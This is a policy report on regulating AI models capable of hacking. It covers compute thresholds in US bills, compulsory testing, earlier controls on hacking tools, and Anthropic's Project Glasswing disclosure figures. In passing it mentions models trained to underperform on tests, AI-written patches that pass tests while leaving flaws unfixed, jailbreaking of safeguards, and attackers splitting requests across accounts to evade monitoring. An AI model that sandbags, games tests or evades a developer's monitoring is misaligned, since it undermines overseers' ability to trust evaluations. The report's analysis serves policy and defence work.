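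Aviation is also an unclear precedent for who should do the testing. The FAA lets approved employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking, but Congress tightened the FAA's control over them in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Such a body could pay salaries that attract good testers and could update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. Its weakness is that the companies it judges would pay for it. American stockbrokers fund a similar body, FINRA, through fees. FINRA has power because brokers who deal with the public must join it, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Without both features, an AI standards body would be another voluntary scheme.

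### The problem with counting operations

Both bills with published texts, and California's law, use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models they cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year fell below that threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the number of operations used to train them had typically been too high, so a regulator relying on those estimates might have assumed that the law covered them.

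Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, these models would not have to enter the testing programme. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would probably still need a verifier, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer. But the required framework, release reports and suspension orders cover only the company's frontier models, so the bill's main protections would not have applied to most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, however well they could hack.

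The gap will widen if developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. If the compute needed for a given level of hacking ability halved every year, then in three years developers could use an eighth of the operations, about 1.25 × 10²⁵, to match a model that only just meets the threshold today.

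Neither bill lets officials lower the threshold on their own. Under one, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution. The other, the FRONTIER Act, requires the under secretary to set the threshold so that it captures dangerous models, taking better algorithms into account, and then allows only increases. That rule made sense if lawmakers expected the threshold to catch too many harmless models, but Kaplan's figures suggest that it would miss dangerous ones. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

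There are other ways to fall below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The act counts the operations used for a model's original training and for later modifications, but it does not mention operations used to train a larger model whose answers were then used to train a smaller one. The size tests also require both spending and revenue. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion on AI development and sold nothing would not count as large, so it would need neither an audit nor a verifier, although it might have a very capable model in-house.

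Compute thresholds have advantages. A developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts, and it cannot lower that number by training the model to underperform on tests. Under a threshold based on capabilities, a model would have to be tested just to determine whether the law requires testing. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it may still be a good way to identify the companies at the frontier, even though it no longer identifies frontier models well.

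A fairly simple fix could be to base the law's coverage on how much a developer spends on AI development, whatever its revenue. Covered developers would put every major new model through a short capability test, and models that did well at hacking or other dangerous tasks would get the full examination.

### The case for compulsion

In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argues that AI developers should not assess themselves and calls for compulsory, independent audits. The signatories include Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, the nonprofit that measured how cheaply an attacker could break several models. They write that AI companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that voluntary disclosure reveals only what the companies allow.

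Leading developers already invite outsiders to attack their models, so defenders of the present system can argue that a legal duty would add little. But those developers largely decide what the testers may see and publish, and a law could change that. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill goes furthest on access, since officials would do the testing and could demand the weights, but it does not require them to publish the results. The FRONTIER Act requires publication but lets the developer choose the verifier.

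A second argument is economic. A developer earns revenue from releasing a model that can hack, but if an attacker uses the model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital bears the loss, and it may never have been the developer's customer. A developer that weighs only its own costs will therefore test less than it would if it had to pay for the damage.

Making developers liable for the damage their models cause would be a useful addition to testing, but it can't replace testing for the worst cases. Economists who dislike detailed regulation would usually prefer liability because it lets developers decide how to prevent the damage. The Senate draft's duty to prevent catastrophic risks somewhat resembles this approach. But lawsuits work poorly for hacking because victims seldom know which model an attacker used, let alone whether the attack would have failed without it. And if a single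 incident caused many billions of dollars in damage, some developers could not pay.

Developers can also leave voluntary schemes, and they have a reason to if testing delays them while their rivals keep selling. Making testing compulsory for all developers removes that disadvantage.

If critics of the American scheme are right that developers can no longer safely refuse to take part, the scheme is already compulsory in practice. But informal pressure is a bad substitute for a law. Officials can apply it to one company and not another, and they may stop when they lose interest. A company can also stay in a voluntary scheme while giving the testers less time or an older version of the model.

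### Objections and replies

Opponents of compulsory tests can point out that the tests are immature. Researchers disagree about methods, and benchmarks become too easy within months. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, replies that the FRONTIER Act does not write any one method into law. Competing verifiers can improve their methods, and the government holds them to a single public standard. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute.

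Letting verifiers choose their methods deals with the danger of an outdated test, but if verifiers compete for the same few clients, they may do so by being lenient. The bill's standard, that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, is vague enough to permit this. The under secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could require every assessment to include attacks by experts, with the experts' access and hours recorded. This would rule out a review done entirely on paper and still leave the choice of method open.

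The shortage of testers is a harder practical problem. CREST, the testers' industry body, does not yet accredit anyone to test AI. The number of assessments need not be large, though. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the FRONTIER Act targets only a "handful of companies". If five developers met the criteria for the top tier, verifiers would have to produce at least ten reports a year. They could subcontract specialised work, such as tests of biological risk, but would remain responsible for the result. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would need more government testers, and Congress would have to pay for them.

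Industry critics worry about cost and delay. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. According to LawAI's commentary, that draft would have put CAISI in charge of the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids delay because verifiers report on a regular schedule and developers can release a model without waiting for a report. The drawback is that a new model can reach the public up to six months before the next regular report.

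A law could instead require testing before release but set a deadline, after which the developer could release the model even if the testers had not finished. UK AISI's experts have often broken a model's safeguards within hours, so even a short testing period can produce useful findings about safeguards. Capability tests may take longer, but a developer can start them while still preparing the release. A deadline also matters to people who defend networks, who must also wait for a better model.

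The July breach led lawmakers to call for compulsory tests before deployment, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Such tests would not catch everything, because a model can also do harm while its developer is still using it internally. Most of the debate about blocking releases overlooks this stage, but the FRONTIER Act covers it. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks of internal use about every three months.

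Some critics fear that official tests would make people trust AI too much. The FRONTIER Act is open to this objection because readers could easily mistake a verifier's opinion that risks are at "acceptable levels" for a certificate of safety. The report must describe any limits on the verifier's work, which helps. But developers may redact details of their safeguards and cybersecurity from the published version, so readers could see the verdict and little of the evidence behind it. Buyers would learn more, without attackers getting instructions, if the published version had to state at least how long the testers worked, what access they had and how serious their successes were.

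Rules can also protect large companies by burdening small ones. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers address this risk well, since a start-up training a frontier model would have to publish a report and disclose incidents but would not need a verifier. The more likely form of capture is that verifiers become lenient toward the developers that hire them. In a market of five clients, a verifier that offends one risks losing a fifth of its possible customers. The bill requires disclosure of funding and a yearly government study of verifiers' independence, but it never requires a developer to change verifiers. If the under secretary assigned verifiers in rotation, a developer could not reward a lenient one with another contract.

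Finally, a developer in another country might release an equally dangerous model without any test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act cover foreign companies that do business in the United States, and the Senate bill's ban explicitly includes publishing a model's weights. But a company with no American staff or assets could ignore the fine, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Gottheimer's companion bill would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal government systems, but it would not affect private users or criminals.

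This is a strong reason to doubt that American tests will keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation, but a much weaker reason not to test. If foreign models reach the same level some months after American ones, defenders can learn from capability tests of American models what attackers will soon be able to download.

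## How hacking tools were governed before AI models

Security testers and criminals were using the same hacking tools long before AI models could hack. Governments have punished people who supply such tools for use in crime and have required licences to export some of them, while some makers have sold only to buyers they had checked. Criminals and abusive governments got round all of these controls, and some of the rules also made defenders' work harder. The controls were mostly designed for tools that makers supply to users, whereas the developers of the strongest AI models keep the models on their own computers.

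### Punishing the act

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on computer crime, requires its members to outlaw breaking into computers. Article 6 also requires them to outlaw making, selling, importing, distributing or possessing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for break-ins or similar offences, if the person intends somebody to use it that way. This applies even if no break-in has happened.

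The Council of Europe's treaty covers tools made primarily for crime. The drafters debated the word "primarily" at length, according to the treaty's explanatory report. They considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but prosecutors could rarely have proved that a tool had no other use. They also rejected covering every tool and letting guilt depend on intent alone. The wording they chose usually excludes dual-use tools, and a separate paragraph exempts tools made for authorised testing or for protecting a system.

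A tester who writes a password-guessing program and runs it on a client's mail server with the client's permission commits no offence. If she later sells the program to a gang, Article 6 may still not apply, because she did not design it primarily for crime. Prosecutors would then have to show that she helped the gang with a particular break-in.

Members can opt out of most of the article, so national laws differ. Britain's is stricter than the treaty. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it an offence to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer crime, even if the supplier doesn't want it used that way. The section contains no written exception for testers. Security researchers objected that criminals are likely to use almost any popular testing tool. Guidance partly addresses this objection by telling British prosecutors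 to consider how the supplier distributed the tool. Sending it to a closed list of vetted professionals, rather than posting it openly, counts in the supplier's favour.

Laws like these harm defenders mainly by leaving them unsure what is legal. When Germany passed its version in 2007, some developers took their testing tools offline or moved them abroad. Germany's constitutional court ruled two years later that the law does not cover a tool merely because criminals could use it, but cautious researchers had already changed what they published.

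The main weakness is that criminal law works only if the police can identify and arrest the attacker. A ransomware gang in a country that will not extradite its members has little to fear from Article 6.

The article would not usually apply to the developer of a cyber-capable model either, because a general-purpose model is not designed primarily for crime. Someone who removed a model's safeguards and advertised it to criminals would be easier to prosecute, since the treaty also covers tools "adapted" for offences. The British wording is riskier for developers. A company that opens a strong hacking model to everyone almost certainly expects some customers to misuse it, and the prosecutors' guidance gives it a reason to check who its customers are.

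### Licensing the export

In the early 2010s, researchers found that governments were using European spyware against their critics. For example, Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates used products from two companies against the activist Ahmed Mansoor. In 2013, partly because of pressure from campaigners, the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to its list of weapons and dual-use goods that should need an export licence. The Arrangement is a group of states that agree on what the list includes, and it had 41 members at the time.

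The group defined intrusion software as software specially designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract or change data or take control. The entry covers the systems that generate, deliver or command this software, but does not require a licence for the software itself. It also covers the "technology" for developing intrusion software, which includes technical knowledge such as an explanation of how an exploit works.

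That last category caused most of the trouble when the US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015. Under the draft, a researcher in Ohio who found a vulnerability in a German company's mail software might have needed a licence to email the company an exploit proving that the flaw was real. She would probably not have needed one to publish the exploit for everyone, including criminals, because export rules generally exempt published information. The draft therefore penalised coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately so that the maker can fix it before it becomes public.

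The security companies Symantec and FireEye also said the definition was too broad because it covered ordinary protective products that change how other programs run, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Some companies feared they would also need licences to show exploits to foreign colleagues in their American offices. The department withdrew the draft after receiving many objections.

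The United States then went back to the other members to change the wording, and brought security specialists into the talks. One of them, the vulnerability disclosure expert Katie Moussouris, described the negotiations in The Hill. In December 2017 the group exempted information that people share across borders to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change. Its author had worried that the old text would also stop investigators from sharing the software criminals use to control botnets (networks of infected computers).

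The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. It requires a licence for the listed tools but has a broad exception, so most sales to private buyers in friendly countries need no application. The exception does not cover sales to the governments of China, Russia and many other countries, or sales where the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The owner's permission is also the central question in the criminal law.

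Defenders got much of what they had asked for, but they had to learn a complicated set of rules. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, includes a separate question in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) on how the rule treats technology sent abroad to disclose a flaw. Penetration testers have gained less than people who report flaws. In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, Bromley and Brockmann (2026) note continuing concerns that the export control entries cover testers' tools and techniques, and recommend that governments give more detailed guidance.

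### Where the licences leaked

In some of the worst failures of export control, a government had approved the export. The Wassenaar list is not legally binding, and each member decides whether to grant a licence. Human Rights Watch used freedom of information requests to trace exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda, although under EU rules governments are supposed to consider the buyer's human rights record.

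Other tools never needed an export licence. Bromley and Brockmann describe reports of companies exporting phone data extraction systems that fell outside the list's technical definitions. Since 2021 the EU has had a "catch-all" rule for unlisted surveillance tools that might be used for repression, but Bromley and Brockmann found no report of any member state using it. Human Rights Watch points out that the rule relies heavily on exporters to report risks in their own sales.

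Hackers for hire are an even harder case, because their tools may never cross a border. A firm can break into a victim's email from its own office and send the client only the stolen messages.

Hosted software causes a similar problem, because a customer can use it on the maker's server without downloading it. Governments disagree about whether this is an export and, if so, when the company needs a licence. Germany's licensing authority can require one when a company uploads controlled software to a server, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2025). The same question helped make the June 2026 order against Anthropic contentious.

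SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Bromley and Brockmann work, credits export controls and sanctions with "significant results" against the spread and misuse of spyware. A British official told the two researchers that Britain had used its own, wider catch-all rules to control exports of several kinds of surveillance technology. But outsiders cannot easily check how well licensing works, because the EU publishes what its members exported separately from where the goods went. Readers usually cannot tell which country received which tool.

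### Checking the buyer

Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool released in 2012, lets a tester imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. The tester plants a small program on one machine. The program reports to a server the tester controls and waits for commands, such as to steal passwords or move to other machines. Customers such as a bank's testing team can buy a licence after the tool's maker vets them, which should exclude known criminals.

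Criminals used it anyway, by removing the licence checks from older versions and trading the cracked copies on illegal marketplaces. In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service. According to Microsoft, they took over more than 80% of the health service's IT system and forced the organisation of more than 100,000 people offline. Microsoft also estimates that criminals used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years.

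Vetting had little effect on these attackers because they were not customers. A maker can reject every suspicious applicant and still lose control of the tool if one copy leaks. Criminals with a working old version also do not need the maker's updates.

Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, therefore targeted the unauthorised copies themselves. In 2023 it joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organisations share information about attacks, in a campaign that used court orders and technical measures. The partners looked for servers running unauthorised copies and asked hosting companies to shut those servers down. They also seized more than 200 domains. Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that these were generally under US jurisdiction because the partners had gone through American courts.

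Police also took part. In June 2024, an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave internet companies in 27 countries the addresses of 690 suspect servers. The companies had taken down 593 of them (86%) by the end of the week, according to Europol, the EU's police agency.

By March 2025, the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to Fortra (The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*). The partners usually had illegal servers shut down within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks elsewhere.

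This is the best evidence that a maker can recover some control over a tool after losing it. But Fortra was measuring its own campaign, and it could count only the copies it found. The 80% fall was also in the use of one product, so it does not show that attacks fell as much. Some criminals had already moved to alternatives such as Sliver, a free testing tool that anyone can download. Even shutting down a copy within a week may be too late for a hospital, since a ransomware gang can cripple a network in days.

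Defenders who buy the real product have to pay for a licence and pass the checks. That is a small burden for an established testing firm and a larger one for a student or a volunteer who looks after a charity's network. Sliver and similar free tools reduce the burden because people who are refused a licence can use them instead, but criminals can use them too.

### The Pall Mall Process

The most recent international effort tries to combine these approaches. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to restrain the market for commercial hacking tools, including spyware, hacking for hire, and trade in vulnerabilities and exploits. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such products, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

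The Pall Mall Process's first agreement was the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which 27 countries have signed. Among other things, these countries promise to use export controls against irresponsible use of hacking tools. On 11 November 2026 the process added guidelines for the companies that make, sell or finance the tools. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany and Japan (Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*).

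Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical protections against misuse, monitor and report abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Campaigners had also wanted the guidelines to require a "kill switch", a way for the maker to disable a tool after selling it, according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*. The final text does not require one.

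Both documents are voluntary and carry no penalties. Governments could still pressure companies, because they buy many of the tools and license their export, but so far there is little sign of this. A 2026 study described in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) found little evidence that any signatory of the states' code had changed its behaviour. Seven signatories, including the United States, France and Germany, still hosted spyware companies or their infrastructure. The accord is an alliance of technology companies, some of whose products are spyware targets, but the study's finding is consistent with the lack of any system for tracking what signatories do.

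Israel and India, where several important suppliers are based, also do not take part in the process. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights investigator, told Panagiotopoulos that the states' code encourages further use of spyware by treating some of it as responsible. In the same article, Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs warns that the code will have hardly any political effect without a way to hold signatories to account. She doubts that signatories will accept one voluntarily, because many governments consider these tools important to their security.

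The process has probably hindered ordinary defenders little, because it is not binding. If governments turned the guidelines into law, they would have to distinguish a company that sells exploits to spies from a researcher who reports a flaw, as the Wassenaar members did in 2017. The November conference also discussed what AI would mean for the process, but the published accounts mention no decision.

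### When the maker keeps the tool

The older controls fit a hosted AI model unevenly:

| | Acts (Budapest Convention) | Exports (Wassenaar) | Buyers (Cobalt Strike) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the control restricts | Supplying or using a tool for crime | Sending a listed tool or technology abroad | Who can get a licence from the maker |
| Cost to defenders | Fear of prosecution under vague laws | Licences and legal advice; the 2015 draft would have hindered disclosure | Price, checks and refusals |
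| Main leak | Attackers the police cannot reach | Approved sales to abusive governments; services that cross no border | Cracked copies |
| Fit with a hosted model | Catches criminal users, seldom the developer | Unclear, because customers never receive the model | Good, because the developer can keep checking after the sale |

A bank's testers run Cobalt Strike on their own server, so its seller, Fortra, does not normally see whom they attack. Customers of a hosted AI model send every request to the developer's computers, which lets the developer monitor how they use it. If an account probed its own company's mail server on Monday and a hospital's on Tuesday, the developer could notice the change, ask for proof of permission and suspend the account if none arrived. A check at the time of sale would miss that change. Monitoring also has limits. The hospital might be a new client, and the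 developer cannot see the contract. A careful attacker can also divide the work among several accounts or models so that no request looks suspicious.

Monitoring also puts honest customers at risk. A tester's requests may describe flaws that the client has not yet fixed, so anyone who stole the developer's records could learn where to attack.

A developer that can see its tool being misused may still do nothing about it. In December 2026 Poland's prime minister said that NSO Group, the Israeli developer of the spyware Pegasus, had full access to the data its customers gathered (The Hacker News' *Poland’s PM Says NSO Group Had Full Access to Data* (2026)). A previous Polish government had used Pegasus on political opponents. If the prime minister is right, NSO could have seen who the targets were. Monitoring by the developer is therefore weak protection unless the developer must act on what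 it finds and someone outside the company can check that it did.

Hosting also lets the developer change a tool that people are already using. Fortra could improve the protections in new versions of Cobalt Strike, but criminals kept using old ones. When a developer changes the safeguards on a hosted model, the change reaches every customer at once, and nobody can go back to the earlier version unless the developer still offers it. This is valuable when testers find a universal jailbreak, but it is a problem for a defender if a new filter starts blocking exploits halfway through a penetration test. Customers would benefit from notice of such changes, or at least a quick way to appeal.

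Finally, the developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone soon after receiving the government's letter in June, whereas about a fifth of the cracked copies were still in use after two years of work by Fortra and its partners. The developer of a hosted model in effect has the kill switch that campaigners failed to get into the Pall Mall guidelines. But withdrawing a model takes it away from defenders as well as attackers, and attackers may find it easier to switch to another model because they don't need approval from an employer or client. Suspending individual accounts harms defenders less, provided the developer can tell which accounts to suspend.

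A developer has these powers only while nobody else has the weights. Stolen or published copies of a model could be harder to suppress than cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Investigators found many illegal Cobalt Strike servers because the servers had to communicate with hacked machines over the internet, but someone can use a copied model to search downloaded software for flaws entirely offline.

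## Project Glasswing and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything comparable. The project produced reports of flaws much faster than people could deal with them. By November, open-source maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

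### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. In the weeks before the announcement, Anthropic used it to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine.

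Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and it wanted defenders to have access first. It also had no safeguards that it trusted to block the most dangerous uses. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model before releasing a model of this class to everyone.

Some observers saw the launch as marketing. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared the launch to OpenAI's publicising of the dangers of GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic gained from the attention, but outsiders have since tested the model, so the evidence about its abilities no longer comes only from the company.

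### Who was admitted and on what terms

The 11 launch partners were all based in the United States. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement.

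Members could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, and to run penetration tests on their systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Members agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they were able, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

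On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements before using the model.

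### What the tests showed

Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. The evidence of a large improvement is strong for exploiting vulnerabilities but weaker for finding them.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the most realistic public test, which UK AISI ran on a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed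 a second exercise, built around industrial control systems, in three of ten.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. In one of them, ExploitGym, a model receives descriptions of 898 real vulnerabilities and must use each one to run code on the target, with the usual protections switched off. Another, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, leaves the protections on, and awards up to 16 points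 for how far the model gets.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that sceptics who had called the two models equal were often looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

It is harder to judge how much better Mythos is at finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, and in May 262% more. These increases don't prove that the model is much better, because Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mozilla's results are somewhat better evidence because they compare models within one organisation. Its engineers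 fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as they had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, though they may have searched harder the second time.

The model did much worse on curl, a widely used data-transfer tool that several AI scanners had already examined. It reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's lead maintainer says only one was real, and it was minor (Stenberg (2026), *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). He saw no evidence that the model beat the earlier tools. Those tools had still left vulnerabilities to find. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort then found 18 more, and Mythos Preview had missed at least the 25-year-old one.

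Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it can write an exploit to check whether a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may be the time this saves for the people who review its findings.

### From a finding to an installed patch

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. Mythos Preview worked out how to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so an attacker could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

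A finding in an open-source project starts as a candidate, which may be wrong. Anthropic normally passes it to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, rates its severity and writes a report. The report goes privately to the project's maintainers. By convention, they have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. If they release a patch sooner, the finder waits about 45 more days so that users can install it. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that the details have not been altered. Once it has sent the report, Anthropic adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery, but it does not name the project or the type of flaw until the disclosure period ends.

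The maintainers then write, test and release a patch. For a library like wolfSSL, device makers must also include the new version in their own updates, and owners must install those updates. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so unpatched devices can be in more danger than before.

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows how far the findings had got by 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
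|---|---|
| Candidates from all Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The 94% includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers may never fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the firms' review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

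The severity of the flaws is even less certain. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

### How many flaws have been fixed

A much lower figure than 629 circulated in November. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. He counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, and got 217. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a "staggering failure". Maintainers had received another 4,866 reports, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, so the share fixed was about 4%:

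217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) ≈ 0.043.

This figure understates repairs. The dashboard's 629 patches are about 12% of the reports, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that they include fixes that maintainers released without ever answering Anthropic. The company does not explain why the ledger lags so far behind, but it reveals details of a finding only after the disclosure period has ended, which may account for part of the gap. The choice of source also affects the trend. Garrity wrote that fixes had stalled, citing the ledger's gain of only 15 between September and November, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period.

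Neither figure covers what the members fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the members together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their first weeks, but nobody has published how many they repaired. Much of any benefit from Glasswing would be in software that outsiders cannot check, so Schneier's complaint that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" is fair here.

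The ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that match another of the company's own. Garrity read them instead as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic was withholding them.

Open-source repairs have been slow. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, according to a copy of the dashboard's text that Openwall (2026) preserved. Even if all 629 patches made by November were for those early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no patch after more than five months, well past the usual 90 days. Some of the reports may since have turned out to be duplicates or mistakes, which would lower that share, but many of the 629 patches must have been for later reports, which would raise it.

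VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published vulnerabilities and knows of attacks using only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very useful to attackers. Attackers would also have used few of them if defenders had fixed the dangerous ones in time, so the count is weak evidence for either explanation.

### Why repairs lag behind

The first shortage is of people to check findings. In October, Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate them. It also has not had time to report many of the flaws it has confirmed. Other people can find a flaw before Anthropic reports it, and Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before they received Anthropic's report.

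Maintainers' capacity is the tighter limit. Many are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that average can only include flaws already patched. Companies fixed their own code far more quickly, since they didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer to change it. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

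In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that sign up. Projects no longer wait for outside firms to review the reports, but their maintainers have to do that work themselves. Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with serious reports, and curl joined. Of the 45 findings curl received, 41 identified real problems, but most of these were trivial, and Stenberg wrote that it seemed reasonable to reconsider taking part if this continued. Many of the findings were ordinary bugs with no effect on security. By VulnCheck's count, curl had decided that 19 of the first 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and had confirmed six that were, all of low severity.

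Many Glasswing members have AI write patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated vulnerabilities, and few of the patches passed. To pass, a patch had to close every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. The models often closed some routes and missed others, or added code that satisfied the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Simpler flaws are probably easier for them to fix, but a maintainer still has to read each patch to know whether it works.

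Money could help if it reached the people who know the code, because their time is the scarce resource. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, with patching as one of its aims, but the fund consists of credits for using Claude.

### The argument over the small circle

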